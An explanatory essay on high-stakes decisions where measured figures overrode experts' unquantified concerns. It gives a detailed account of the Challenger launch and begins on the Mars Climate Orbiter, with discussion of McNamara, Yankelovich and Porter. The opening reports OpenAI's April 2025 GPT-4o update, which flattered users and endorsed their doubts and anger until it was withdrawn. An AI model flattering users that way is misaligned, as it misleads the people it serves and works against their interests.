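# When Numbers Outweigh Experts' Unquantified Concerns in High-Stakes Technical Decisions

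## What counts as a number, what counts as a concern, and who has to prove what

Organisations that launch spacecraft, certify aircraft or release software to the public base their decisions largely on measurements, but sometimes an experienced person senses a danger that no measurement yet supports. On 27 January 1986, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that built the shuttle's booster rockets, to quantify his worry about cold weather and the boosters' rubber seals. He could not, and Challenger broke apart the next day with seven people aboard. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, although some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within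 days because the model was flattering users and endorsing their doubts and anger. In both cases, the concern was justified but was overridden because no figures supported it.

Eight terms are useful for comparing such decisions. The example of a mechanic with a customer's car on the ramp illustrates them all.

| Term | Meaning | At the garage |
|---|---|---|
| Unquantified concern | A worry raised by someone with relevant expertise who cannot, at the time of decision, support it with a measurement or calculation that others accept | The mechanic thinks the brake pedal feels soft but has no reading to show for it |
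| Formal number | A test score, model output, statistic or risk estimate that the organisation's own procedure recognises as evidence | The brake tester gives a figure inside the legal limit |
| Justification requirement | A rule or habit by which a concern counts only if data support it or if it comes in a prescribed written form | The manager orders brake work only after a failed reading |
| Burden of proof | The question of who must produce the evidence, those who want to proceed or those who want to stop | Must the mechanic show that the brakes are bad, or the owner that they are good? |
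| Default decision | What happens if nobody proves anything | The owner drives the car away at five o'clock |
| Proxy | Something measurable that stands in for what one cares about | Braking force on a dry roller stands in for safety on a wet hill |
| False alarm | A concern about a danger that was not there | The mechanic strips the brakes and finds them sound |
| Missed hazard | A real danger that did not stop the decision | The car leaves with a leaking brake line |

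The burden of proof is easy to confuse with the default decision, which is what happens if nobody proves anything. A garage might officially put the burden on the owner but still return the car at five because nobody checked it. When the evidence is thin on both sides, as it usually is when the concern is unquantified, the default determines the outcome. Robert Lund, the vice-president who presented the engineers' first recommendation against launching Challenger, told the Presidential Commission that his company had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but spent that evening trying to prove that it was not.

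False alarms are also harder to detect than missed hazards. A missed hazard can stay hidden because it need not cause an accident. A leaking brake line may hold for months, and every uneventful trip will look like a reason for confidence. But a false alarm is even harder to recognise, because a decision to stop usually removes the chance to learn whether the danger was there. If a mechanic's warning keeps a car off the road, the owner won't learn whether it was right unless someone takes the brakes apart.

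### What "no data" can mean

When people say afterwards that an expert "had no data", they may be describing different situations. Sometimes the expert has no evidence to point to, as when a mechanic distrusts a car but can't say why. Such a worry can still be correct, since experience teaches people more than they can put into words, but a listener has little to go on except the expert's track record.

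Often, though, experts have evidence that the procedure does not recognise, such as photographs, worn parts they have handled, or a feel for how a system normally behaves. Boisjoly had inspected and photographed seals from earlier flights. OpenAI's testers spent a good deal of time with each new model before its release, in sessions the company called "vibe checks". These were an official part of the review, but when the testers' impressions conflicted with the scores, OpenAI weighed them as "subjective flags" against the positive test results. Other people can check this kind of evidence by looking at the photographs or talking to the model for an afternoon.

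Sometimes an expert does have a number, but colleagues reject it as preliminary, or as coming from too few tests or the wrong conditions. The Challenger case is partly of this kind, though people tend to remember it as a clash between a hunch and hard figures. In an account at the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly lists among the charts for that evening a table of the seals' hardness at different temperatures and another of preliminary data on their resiliency, meaning how well the rubber springs back into shape. But he had no figure connecting temperature with failure that the others on the call would accept.

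These situations overlap, and one person can be in all of them on the same evening, but they call for different remedies. More time or another round of tests may be enough to complete an unfinished number. If the evidence is a photograph that no form has a place for, more tests of the usual kind won't help, and the organisation would have to change what it admits as evidence. If the expert has nothing to show, the only thing left to examine is how often that expert's hunches have been right.

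### McNamara, Yankelovich and Porter

The idea that organisations neglect what they cannot count is older than any of these decisions, and the person most often blamed for this neglect is Robert McNamara, the president of Ford who served as US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968. In his memoir *In Retrospect* (1995), written with Brian VanDeMark, McNamara explains that the war in Vietnam had no front line whose movement could show who was winning, and that a plan is useless unless someone monitors whether it is working. So the Pentagon counted targets destroyed in the North, traffic on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, prisoners, captured weapons and enemy dead. The body count was meant to help show whether General William Westmoreland, the American commander, had reached the "crossover point" he was aiming for, at which the enemy would lose more men than it could replace. McNamara concedes that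 nobody can quantify honour or beauty, but insists that "things you can count, you ought to count", and admits that the reports were often misleading.

Rufus Phillips, a former subordinate of the counter-insurgency specialist Edward Lansdale, describes in *'Tangibles' vs. 'Intangibles' in Vietnam* how Lansdale covered McNamara's desk with handmade pistols, knives and sharpened bamboo sticks to argue that a badly equipped enemy was winning on ideas. McNamara listened for about ten minutes and asked if that was all. On another occasion, Lansdale proposed adding an "x factor" to McNamara's list of indicators, meaning the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara struck it out because he could not measure it.

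Phillips was on Lansdale's side of that quarrel, and McNamara was defending his reputation, so neither is a neutral witness. Even if both accounts are accurate, they describe different failures. Lansdale complained that the Pentagon left out what it could not measure, whereas the body count was a bad measurement of something countable. In the spring of 1967 Westmoreland concluded that the crossover point had arrived, while the CIA judged that enemy forces were still growing, and McNamara grants that the CIA was right. Since both sides were estimating enemy strength, their dispute is poor evidence that figures had outweighed an intuition.

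In 1971 Daniel Yankelovich, an American market researcher and public opinion analyst, coined the term "the McNamara fallacy" for the habit of meeting a complex problem by measuring only the parts that are easy to quantify, either because the rest is difficult or because people assume it is unimportant or unreal. He described four steps, each worse than the last. First, people measure what is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Second, they disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary figure, which is misleading. Third, they presume that what they left out does not matter much, which he called blindness. Finally, they say that it does not exist, which he called suicide. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reprints the passages from the trade magazine *Sales Management* of 15 November 1971.

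The magazine printed the four steps in 1971, a year before *Corporate Priorities*, the study that writers often credit for them, as Stavrow does in *The McNamara Fallacy*. Yankelovich had probably already presented the material in an October 1971 speech to the Sales Executives Club of New York; *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) mentions a speech of his to that club. The connection with the war is also looser than the name suggests, since Yankelovich was talking to marketers. A comment on the newsletter Sketchplanations, citing the magazine article, traces the name to Yankelovich's work with Ford when McNamara was there, while other accounts say he blamed the method for American failure in Vietnam. The definition and the four steps mention neither Ford nor the war, and they work well as a general warning about management.

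An organisation can have a justification requirement, which is a rule, without holding the mistaken belief known as Yankelovich's fallacy. A manager may be fairly sure that an engineer's worry is real and important but still decline to act on it because the procedure accepts only figures.

The historian of science Theodore Porter argues that organisations limit their own discretion in this way largely in response to distrust. He made the argument in *Trust in Numbers* (1995, reissued 2020) and restated it in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). Members of a close-knit group can rely on one another's unspoken skill and judgement, but outsiders cannot, so they insist on a public method with impersonal rules. Porter calls quantification "a technology of distance". The more common explanations are that officials use figures because figures worked so well in physics,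 or because calculation gives experts power.

His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law allowed the Corps to build a flood-control project only if it found that the benefits exceeded the costs. At first the calculations could be loose, since the members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts. Then electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, sent representatives to the hearings to challenge the figures. The Corps also fought for more than a decade with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over which of them would build a dam on the Kings River in California, and the two agencies' methods gave contradictory answers. Conflicts like these led to uniform rules for counting costs and benefits, and brought in economists to apply them, which left the engineers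 with less discretion.

In the 1920s and 1930s, prominent American accountants argued that figures alone often mislead and that reading a company's books is an art. Government regulators, worried about investors' confidence, wanted standard categories and largely won. Porter takes this as a sign of the profession's weakness, because a stronger profession would have kept the right to interpret the numbers.

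Porter does not advocate intuition, however. Jerome Ravetz's 1997 review of the book, *In Numbers We Trust*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how accountants and actuaries in Victorian Britain persuaded the government to rely on their skill and on private understandings. Ravetz connects that closed style of regulation with the complacency behind Britain's "mad cow" epidemic, during which the government failed even to set up a database of affected herds. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Triple Canopy, Porter warns that people who decide by discretion may favour those close to them, to the disadvantage of anyone they see as different, though he also thinks that professional judgement can temper rules.

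Porter's thesis is about why the rule exists and leaves open whether the rule produces good decisions. It also fits NASA, which spends public money and answers to Congress, better than OpenAI, which had no rival agency or congressional committee examining its figures for the GPT-4o update. Outside distrust is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation at OpenAI, and experiments on how individuals weigh numbers suggest an additional one.

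### A weak claim and a strong one

Critics of justification requirements tend to conflate two claims. The weak claim is that such a requirement causes an organisation to lose some correct concerns. The strong claim is that it causes the organisation to lose a larger share of correct concerns than of mistaken ones. The comparison has to use shares, not totals, because there may be more mistaken concerns to begin with.

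An invented example shows the difference between the weak claim and the strong one. Suppose experts raise 100 concerns, of which 20 are about real dangers and 80 are mistaken. One organisation's rule blocks 10 of the correct concerns and 60 of the mistaken ones. The weak claim is true of this rule because it blocks half of the correct concerns. But the rule still works as a filter, because a third of the 30 concerns that get through are correct, compared with a fifth of the original 100. Another organisation's rule blocks 15 of the correct concerns and 40 of the mistaken ones. The strong claim is true of this rule because it blocks three-quarters of the correct concerns but only half of the mistaken ones. Only 5 of the 45 concerns that get through are correct, while choosing 45 at random would have let through about 9 correct ones.

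The weak claim is close to trivial, because hardly any filter is perfect. It can still matter a great deal if each missed hazard kills people and each false alarm delays work by a few days. The strong claim would be far more damaging, and there are arguments for and against it even before looking at any evidence. In its favour, the dangers that are hardest to quantify are those in conditions nobody has tried before, and that may be where an expert's unease is most valuable. Against it, a real danger, unlike an imaginary one, tends to leave traces that somebody can measure.

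Seven decisions provide much of the evidence: the launch of Challenger in 1986, the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999, the foam strike on the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, the return of Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025, and the flight of Artemis II in 2026 with a heat shield that some experts doubted. They are on the list because there is a good record of who said what beforehand, but choosing cases this way is a serious limitation. Accidents lead to inquiries, which find the engineer who objected, while objections to flights that went well are seldom investigated. With Challenger, the Mars Climate Orbiter, Columbia and GPT-4o, the concern did not prevail and proved right, but a count from this list cannot show how common that pattern is. Two or three cases are enough to establish the weak claim. The strong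 claim needs a count of all the concerns that experts raised, including mistaken ones that have since been forgotten.

What the cases can show is how a concern gets lost, and for that they need to be comparable. The same four questions apply to each:

1. What did the expert know, and in what form: nothing definite, evidence that the procedure did not recognise, or a number that others thought unfinished?
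2. What did the formal number measure, and how good a proxy was it for the danger in question?
3. Who had to prove what, and what would have happened if nobody had proved anything?
4. What happened? An accident of the kind the expert feared is strong evidence that the danger was real. A safe landing is weaker evidence that it was not, and neither outcome settles whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew when they made it.

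## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

### Two rings and a gap

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle off its pad. Their manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, delivered each one to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida as steel segments already filled with propellant, and workers there stacked them. Engineers called the seams between segments field joints. At each joint, the rim of the upper segment slid into a groove around the top of the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, circled the booster to close the gap between the steel faces, and a layer of putty shielded them from the burning fuel.

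The rings had to seal the joint during ignition. Gas pressure pushed the primary ring, the one nearer the fuel, across its groove and wedged it into the gap. The same pressure bent the joint, widening the gap to its maximum about six-tenths of a second after ignition. A secondary ring behind the primary one served as a backup, but the bending could lift the steel away from that ring too. In December 1982 NASA therefore reclassified the joint as one with no dependable backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew.

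Inspectors who took apart used boosters found two kinds of damage. One was erosion, where a jet of hot gas had eaten into a ring. The other was blow-by, where gas had got past the primary ring before it seated, leaving soot in the grease on the far side. Blow-by worried Thiokol's engineers more, because a ring that has not yet sealed loses material much faster. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who knew the seals best, described the process to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident as a race between eroding and sealing.

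Cold makes an O-ring slower to seal. After the accident, the Commission found that a squeezed O-ring returns to its shape about five times more readily at 75°F than at 30°F. Cold also hardens the rubber and thickens the grease around it. Boisjoly compared sealing with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack rather than a sponge.

On the morning of 28 January 1986, the air temperature at the pad was 36°F. The Commission estimated that the coldest point of the lowest field joint on the right-hand booster was 28°F, plus or minus five degrees. Cameras recorded smoke coming from that joint within a second of ignition. Flame appeared there at about 58 seconds, the leak breached the external fuel tank, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight. The Commission blamed a design that was too sensitive to several factors, including temperature, the fit of reused segments and the behaviour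 of the putty. The other five field joints did not fail, though some were about as cold.

### A year of soot

Boisjoly's concern dated from January 1985, when a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. When he inspected the boosters afterwards, he found that the grease between the rings in two field joints had turned as black as coal, along 80 degrees of the circumference in one booster and 110 degrees in the other. He thought the cold was responsible and told review boards so in February. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Discovering Leaks in the Primary Seal*, NASA managers insisted that he soften this view for the final board.

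Thiokol then tried to measure the effect. Engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, drew the plates apart at roughly the speed at which the joint opens, and timed how long the ring took to follow. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not caught up after ten minutes, when they ended the test. In August 1985 the company reported these results to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters.

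By the time of the launch, measurements supported the worry about cold O-rings, but they were hard to apply to real flights. The bench test alone would have suggested that flights at 75°F were unsafe, yet most flights at around that temperature came back with undamaged field joints. In a real booster, much of the force that seats the ring comes from gas pressure, which the bench test did not include. The measurements showed how much cold slowed the ring's response, but not the temperature at which a joint would fail.

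### The call

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at the planned launch time of 9.38 the next morning. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, discussed the forecast with Boisjoly and other engineers, then telephoned Allan McDonald, who was representing the company at Kennedy. McDonald wanted engineers, not programme managers, to make the decision. He told Ebeling to bring in Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, and to come up with a minimum launch temperature and the reasons for it.

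The main call began at about 8.45 p.m. Florida time and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida by voice, with only faxed pages to look at. Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting* that the engineers put together fourteen charts in less than an hour. One listed past damage to field joints, and others covered the timing of the seal, soot on earlier flights, the hardness of the rubber and preliminary bench test results. Boisjoly argued that a colder ring would seat later. If the primary ring failed in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, the secondary ring was very likely to work, but after 330 milliseconds it very likely would not. Cold might delay sealing into that later period.

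NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern. He told the Commission he had replied that he couldn't, because he had no data, but that he knew conditions were "away from goodness". Somebody on the line then pointed out that an October 1985 flight, with its O-rings at 75°F, also had soot past its primary rings. This cast doubt on cold as the cause, since the warmest and coldest of the flights with soot both showed blow-by. Boisjoly replied that the colder January flight had far more soot, and that he had seen both sets of hardware himself. When NASA pressed him again for data, he said he had only what was on the charts, and that he had been trying to get more since October.

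Lund presented the conclusion that Challenger should not fly until its O-rings reached 53°F. The engineers' own charts included evidence against this threshold. They recorded that four test motors had fired without blow-by with rings between 47°F and 52°F, and that temperature was not the only thing that controlled blow-by.

The NASA managers objected strongly. George Hardy, a deputy director at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president from whom Mulloy normally took recommendations, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. After Mulloy set out his own reading of the data, Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line.

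The break lasted about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up the table and sketched the joint again for the managers, but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the blackened grease and had no more success. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers.

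When the call resumed, Kilminster read out a new rationale from handwritten notes. He conceded that the rings would be 20°F colder than on the January 1985 flight, harder and slower to seat, and might let more gas past. But he concluded that the launch would not be significantly different from that flight, and recommended going ahead. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

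Reinartz and Mulloy did not tell the officials above them in the launch decision about the argument. Four of these officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, told the Commission they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

### The case for launching

Thiokol's managers got their most helpful figure from tests in which technicians cut material out of O-rings to find out when they would stop sealing. A ring with 0.125 inch cut away, close to half its thickness, still sealed. The worst erosion on the January 1985 flight had been 0.038 inch, so Kilminster could claim a margin of three to one. Mason said this point had not come across clearly in the earlier discussion and had been important in the caucus.

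The test results were a poor proxy for the danger that evening. The tests measured how much of a ring could be missing before it leaked, but Boisjoly was asking whether a complete ring would get into position in time. Mulloy himself testified that the full-scale tests of damaged rings had taken place at ambient temperature. Other evidence on the call had similar problems, including some of the engineers' own.

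| Evidence | What people drew from it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of January 1985, rings at 53°F, heavy black soot | Cold makes blow-by worse | A single flight |
| Flight of October 1985, rings at 75°F, some soot | Temperature does not separate good flights from bad | The soot was lighter and covered less of the joint |
| Four test motors, rings at 47–52°F, no blow-by | The joint works below 53°F | Technicians had filled holes in the putty before firing, which they could not do on a flight |
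| Gas tests at 30°F, no leak | A ring can seal at 30°F | The ring sat in a solid metal block that did not flex as the joint does |
| Bench test of how fast a ring springs back | A cold ring cannot follow the opening gap | Preliminary, and without the gas pressure that helps to seat a ring |
| Rings with 0.125 inch cut away still sealed | A large margin over any erosion seen so far in a field joint | Measured lost material, not delay in the cold |

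Mulloy and Hardy defended their position before the Commission. Mulloy said that the shuttle had flown 24 times under launch rules that set no limit on joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch. He thought the engineers' data gave no reason to abandon the argument NASA had used to justify flying since 1982, that the primary ring would seal by itself. He denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, saying that Thiokol had asked for the break. Hardy recalled a thorough, professional discussion in which anyone could speak, similar in tone to many others before a flight.

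By the standards of an ordinary readiness review, the case for a 53°F limit was weak. The limit came from one flight, test motors had worked at lower temperatures, and a warm flight had also leaked. McDonald, who opposed the launch, told the Commission in February that much of the data had been inconclusive. On the call, he had said that cold would slow both O-rings but would affect the primary one much more, because the leak test before launch pushes it to the wrong side of its groove. Hardy took this as support for launching, since it implied that the secondary ring was in the right place. McDonald had meant it as a reason to check the timing.

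The weak point in NASA's defence is that flaws in the argument for a 53°F minimum did not justify launching at 29°F, the ring temperature that Thiokol predicted. McDonald made this point to Mulloy and Reinartz during the break. He could see why they disputed 53°F, but he asked how they could accept a launch below 40°F when Reinartz believed that the motors were qualified only between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was forecast at 55°F. That figure was accurate, but McDonald told the Commission that this reading of the limit was ridiculous, because such a mass of propellant would stay warm through hours of extreme cold while the rubber in the joints froze.

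McDonald also suggested waiting until late afternoon, when he expected temperatures of 48–50°F. NASA's representatives told him they had considered and rejected this because of conditions at one of the emergency landing sites across the Atlantic. A delay of several hours would have been much less disruptive than a new limit for every winter launch, but the argument was mostly about the limit.

### Proving that it would fail

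Officially, those who wanted to fly had the burden of proof. Contractors had to certify readiness in writing, and Hardy would not overrule Thiokol, so a firm refusal would have stopped the countdown. Under those rules, the engineers' concern was already enough to prevent the launch when Lund finished his presentation. Over the next hour, however, the managers came to expect the engineers to prove that launching was unsafe.

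Lund had spent the evening looking for proof that the shuttle was not ready to launch. He told the Commission that he realised only some days later that the roles had switched: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly thought that the whole tone of the call had put the engineers in this position. He did not object to managers overruling engineers, which he had seen happen at other companies, but he thought that NASA should have followed its usual rule and waited when the data were inconclusive about safety.

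The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, showed why the engineers could not have met the demand. He asked Boisjoly if he had been trying to find proof that the seal would fail, and Boisjoly said yes. Feynman pointed out that he could not have found it, because five of the seals did not fail, so any proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The most that anyone could truthfully have claimed was that failure had become more likely, and that would not have met a demand to show that the motor would not work.

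The reason Thiokol's managers gave way is more disputed. The Commission concluded that they reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason said that the remarks from Hardy and Mulloy had made little difference to him and had probably affected the engineers more than the managers, who were used to dealing with people. Lund said that Hardy's reaction had made him wonder what he had missed. Both men had an interest in appearing to have acted on the facts, but Lund's account is quite plausible, because it is reasonable to check one's reasoning when a customer's experts are appalled. However, the managers had no new results about the effects of cold.

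### The flights that nobody plotted

The evidence about temperature was stronger than anyone on the call made it look. The discussion of past flights focused on those that had come back with damaged rings. Ring temperatures on those flights ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern, which seemed to support the view that temperature made no difference. Flights without damage are also evidence, and the Commission included them after the accident. The chart below uses its flight-by-flight table to show the 23 earlier missions whose boosters NASA recovered. Each circle is one flight, and a filled circle means erosion, blow-by or heat damage in at least one field joint.

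| Ring temperature at launch | Flights | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 53–58°F | ●●● | 3 of 3 |
| 63°F | ● | 1 of 1 |
| 66–70°F | ●●○○○○○○○○ | 2 of 10 |
| 72–76°F | ●○○○○○ | 1 of 6 |
| 77–81°F | ○○○ | 0 of 3 |

All four flights below 65°F had damage, compared with three of the nineteen warmer ones. (The Commission wrote three of twenty, apparently counting a flight whose boosters sank.) All four cold flights also came after NASA began, in early 1984, to test the field joints for leaks at a higher air pressure, which tended to blow holes in the putty and let hot gas reach the rings. Among the fifteen flights tested at the higher pressure, all four cold ones had damage but only two of the eleven warm ones did, so the test pressure alone does not explain the pattern.

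Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley worked out what these records implied for Challenger in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). They used logistic regression, a standard method for relating the probability of a yes-or-no event to a measured quantity. With p as the probability that any one of the six primary rings in the field joints suffers damage, and T as the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, their fitted equation was

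log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 T

Each degree of cooling raises the odds of damage by about 12 per cent. The equation gives each ring about a 3 per cent probability of damage at 75°F and 26 per cent at 53°F. At 31°F, the assumed launch temperature, the probability is about 82 per cent, or roughly five damaged rings out of six.

Earlier flights had returned safely with damaged O-rings, so the three statisticians also estimated the chances of the further steps that lead from a scorched primary ring to a failed secondary one. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at no less than 13 per cent at 31°F, compared with at least 2 per cent at 60°F. The 31°F estimate extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight, and data from warmer launches cannot show that the same pattern holds at that temperature. But the calculation needed only information available before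 the launch, and it put a number on Boisjoly's concern that the cold was "away from goodness". With a 13 per cent risk, Challenger was still likely to return safely, in which case the engineers' warning would have looked like a false alarm.

### Whose chart was at fault?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the visual display of data, blamed the way the engineers presented their data. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he criticised the Thiokol charts for listing the damage to earlier flights without the temperatures, and for basing the case about cold mainly on two launches. He drew the graph he thought the engineers should have faxed, with temperature along the bottom, an index of damage up the side and the forecast for the launch far to the left of every earlier flight. He argued that nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

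Wade Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues replied to Tufte in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They objected that the engineers did not have ring temperatures for all the earlier flights available that evening, and that Tufte had mixed ring temperatures with air temperatures. They also argued that his damage index measured the wrong thing, because it combined blow-by, which the engineers feared, with erosion.

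The Commission's table supports that last objection surprisingly well. Before Challenger, blow-by in a field joint had occurred on only two flights, one at 53°F and one at 75°F. The damage at 57°F, 58°F and 63°F was erosion or heating. A plot of blow-by alone would have shown one cold flight and one warm one, the same comparison NASA used against Boisjoly. The two flights differed in the amount and blackness of the soot, and Boisjoly had photographs showing this.

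Tufte is nevertheless right that a full plot would have been a better answer to the demand for data than anything on the fourteen charts. Thiokol's engineers could have drawn one, and Marshall's managers could just as easily have asked for it. It is much less certain that the plot would have stopped the launch. By January 1986 both organisations regarded O-ring erosion as an ordinary result of flying, with a known margin. If shown that cold flights had more erosion, managers might well have replied that a ring can lose 0.125 inch and still seal.

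### How damage became normal

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines that familiarity with damage. Vaughan argued that the people on the call largely followed the rules and habits of their workplace, including a rule that an engineering argument needed quantitative support. She rejected the popular account in which managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how they had come to accept the damage. An organisation gets a result it did not expect, examines it, finds a reason to tolerate it and flies again. Each uneventful flight then makes the deviation seem more normal.

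The history of the joint fits this description well. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, inspectors found 0.053 inch of erosion in one. When erosion recurred in 1984, Thiokol calculated that it could never exceed 0.090 inch, and showed that a ring with 0.095 inch missing would still seal. In 1985 inspectors found that a primary ring in another of the booster's joints, at the nozzle, had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed. Mulloy responded with a formal launch constraint, which barred flights until the problem was dealt with, but then waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. Five days before that launch, staff at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy later called this an error, but it kept the constraint out of the review for the flight.

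Vaughan's account explains why so few people on the call thought anything unusual was going on, which the story of a browbeaten contractor does not. It also explains why Mulloy did not tell his superiors about the dispute. He told the Commission that it had broken no launch rule and required no waiver, so it belonged at his level. However, Boisjoly and Lund both remembered a rule that the contractor must show that it was safe to fly, and that rule was not followed that night. Vaughan is persuasive on how the managers could launch in good conscience, but that doesn't mean they had no rule that would have made them stop.

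If her reading is right and people on both sides of the call accepted that a concern needs data, then Mulloy's questions were routine, and he would have asked the same ones of an engineer whose worry was mistaken. The Challenger case was peculiar in that people had accepted damage for years and no longer treated the obvious signs as warnings, so only evidence of something worse could have counted as new.

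### Ice on the tower

A second contractor, Rockwell, raised a doubt during the same countdown. Kennedy staff had let water run slowly overnight to keep pipes at the pad from freezing, and by morning thick ice covered much of the launch tower. Rockwell had built the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle that carried the crew, and had never seen a launch in such conditions. Its engineers worried that ice bouncing off the launch platform, or sucked in by the boosters as they ignited, could damage the tiles that protected the orbiter from heat.

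NASA engineers in Florida and Texas had calculated the path of ice falling from the tower in the wind and found that none of it would reach the orbiter, even if the wind rose from 10 to 15 knots. Rockwell's engineers broadly agreed about the falling ice, but they could not calculate where ice lying on the platform would go and had no experience from which to estimate it.

Rocco Petrone, who ran Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company did not think it was safe to launch. The message was milder by the time it reached the 9 a.m. meeting. Robert Glaysher, one of those managers, said there that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Arnold Aldrich, who led the meeting, remembered Rockwell refusing to give an unqualified go-ahead because of a small additional risk that nobody could quantify. Horace Lamberth, NASA's director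 of shuttle engineering, did not think it sounded like Rockwell's usual way of saying no. Another Rockwell vice-president, John Peller, had told NASA that serious damage was unlikely but that he could not prove it wouldn't happen.

Aldrich decided to proceed. The Commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and did not conclude that NASA had overridden a refusal, but it observed that NASA again seemed to want a contractor to prove launching was unsafe. Rockwell's wording made its doubt easier to ignore than that of Thiokol's engineers, who had named a temperature and opposed the launch.

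While inspecting the ice between 7 and 9 a.m., the ice team measured the boosters' surface temperatures with an infrared thermometer. They read about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one, which failed. They did not report the readings because no launch rule mentioned surface temperature.

Although ice did not cause the accident, the Commission called the decision to launch over Rockwell's doubts questionable, because NASA knew debris could endanger the flight and had been told that the effect of this ice was unknown. The loss of Challenger neither confirms nor refutes Rockwell's concern, since the orbiter never returned to have its tiles inspected.

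## The Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999

The navigators of the Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA weather satellite, mostly didn't take their concern to the people making the decisions, as the Challenger engineers had. In April 1999 they saw that something was wrong with their calculations of the spacecraft's path and tried to resolve it by e-mail. Five months later the orbiter, which carried no crew, plunged into the atmosphere of Mars, at a loss of about $125 million. Unlike Boisjoly's concern, theirs could have been checked within days using data NASA already had.

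NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California managed the mission and navigated the spacecraft. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built the spacecraft and operated it in flight. The orbiter left Earth on 11 December 1998 and was due to fire its main engine on 23 September 1999 to slow down and enter orbit around Mars. It was then meant to relay signals for the Mars Polar Lander, which was due to arrive on 3 December.

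### Pounds and newtons

The orbiter used spinning wheels to keep itself pointed in the right direction. Sunlight pressing on its off-center solar panel kept twisting the craft, and the wheels spun faster and faster to compensate. From time to time, small thrusters had to fire so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off its path, which the navigators had to account for.

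NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss of the spacecraft to a mismatch of units. Lockheed Martin's ground software calculated the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each thruster firing. The specification called for newton-seconds, but the software gave the results in pound-force seconds. JPL's navigators assumed the figures were metric, and because one pound of force is 4.45 newtons, their model underestimated the impulse of every firing by a factor of 4.45.

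A single firing made little difference, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected. Engineers had planned to flip the craft every day so that the twisting from sunlight would cancel out, but they later decided this was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators. The thrust missing from the navigators' calculations brought the craft in about 170 km too low after a journey of some 669 million km.

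| | Closest approach to Mars |
|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September | 226 km |
| Navigators' estimates during the following week | 150–170 km |
| Estimate about an hour before the engine fired | as low as 110 km |
| Lowest altitude the craft could survive | 80 km |
| Reconstruction after the loss, with the units corrected | 57 km |

The orbiter's signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and controllers never picked it up again. The craft either broke up in the atmosphere or passed through it and went into orbit around the Sun.

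Officials said the slip itself was forgivable. Carl Pilcher, NASA's science director for solar system exploration, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* that people make mistakes all the time and that the systems for catching them had failed. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, regretted "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". But the navigators had recognised that there was an error, even if they didn't know what it was.

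### What the navigators noticed

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use Lockheed Martin's files because the format was wrong. The company e-mailed the navigators when the thrusters fired, and they estimated the effect themselves. Usable files arrived in April 1999. Within a week it was apparent that the figures in them were too small to account for the spacecraft's motion.

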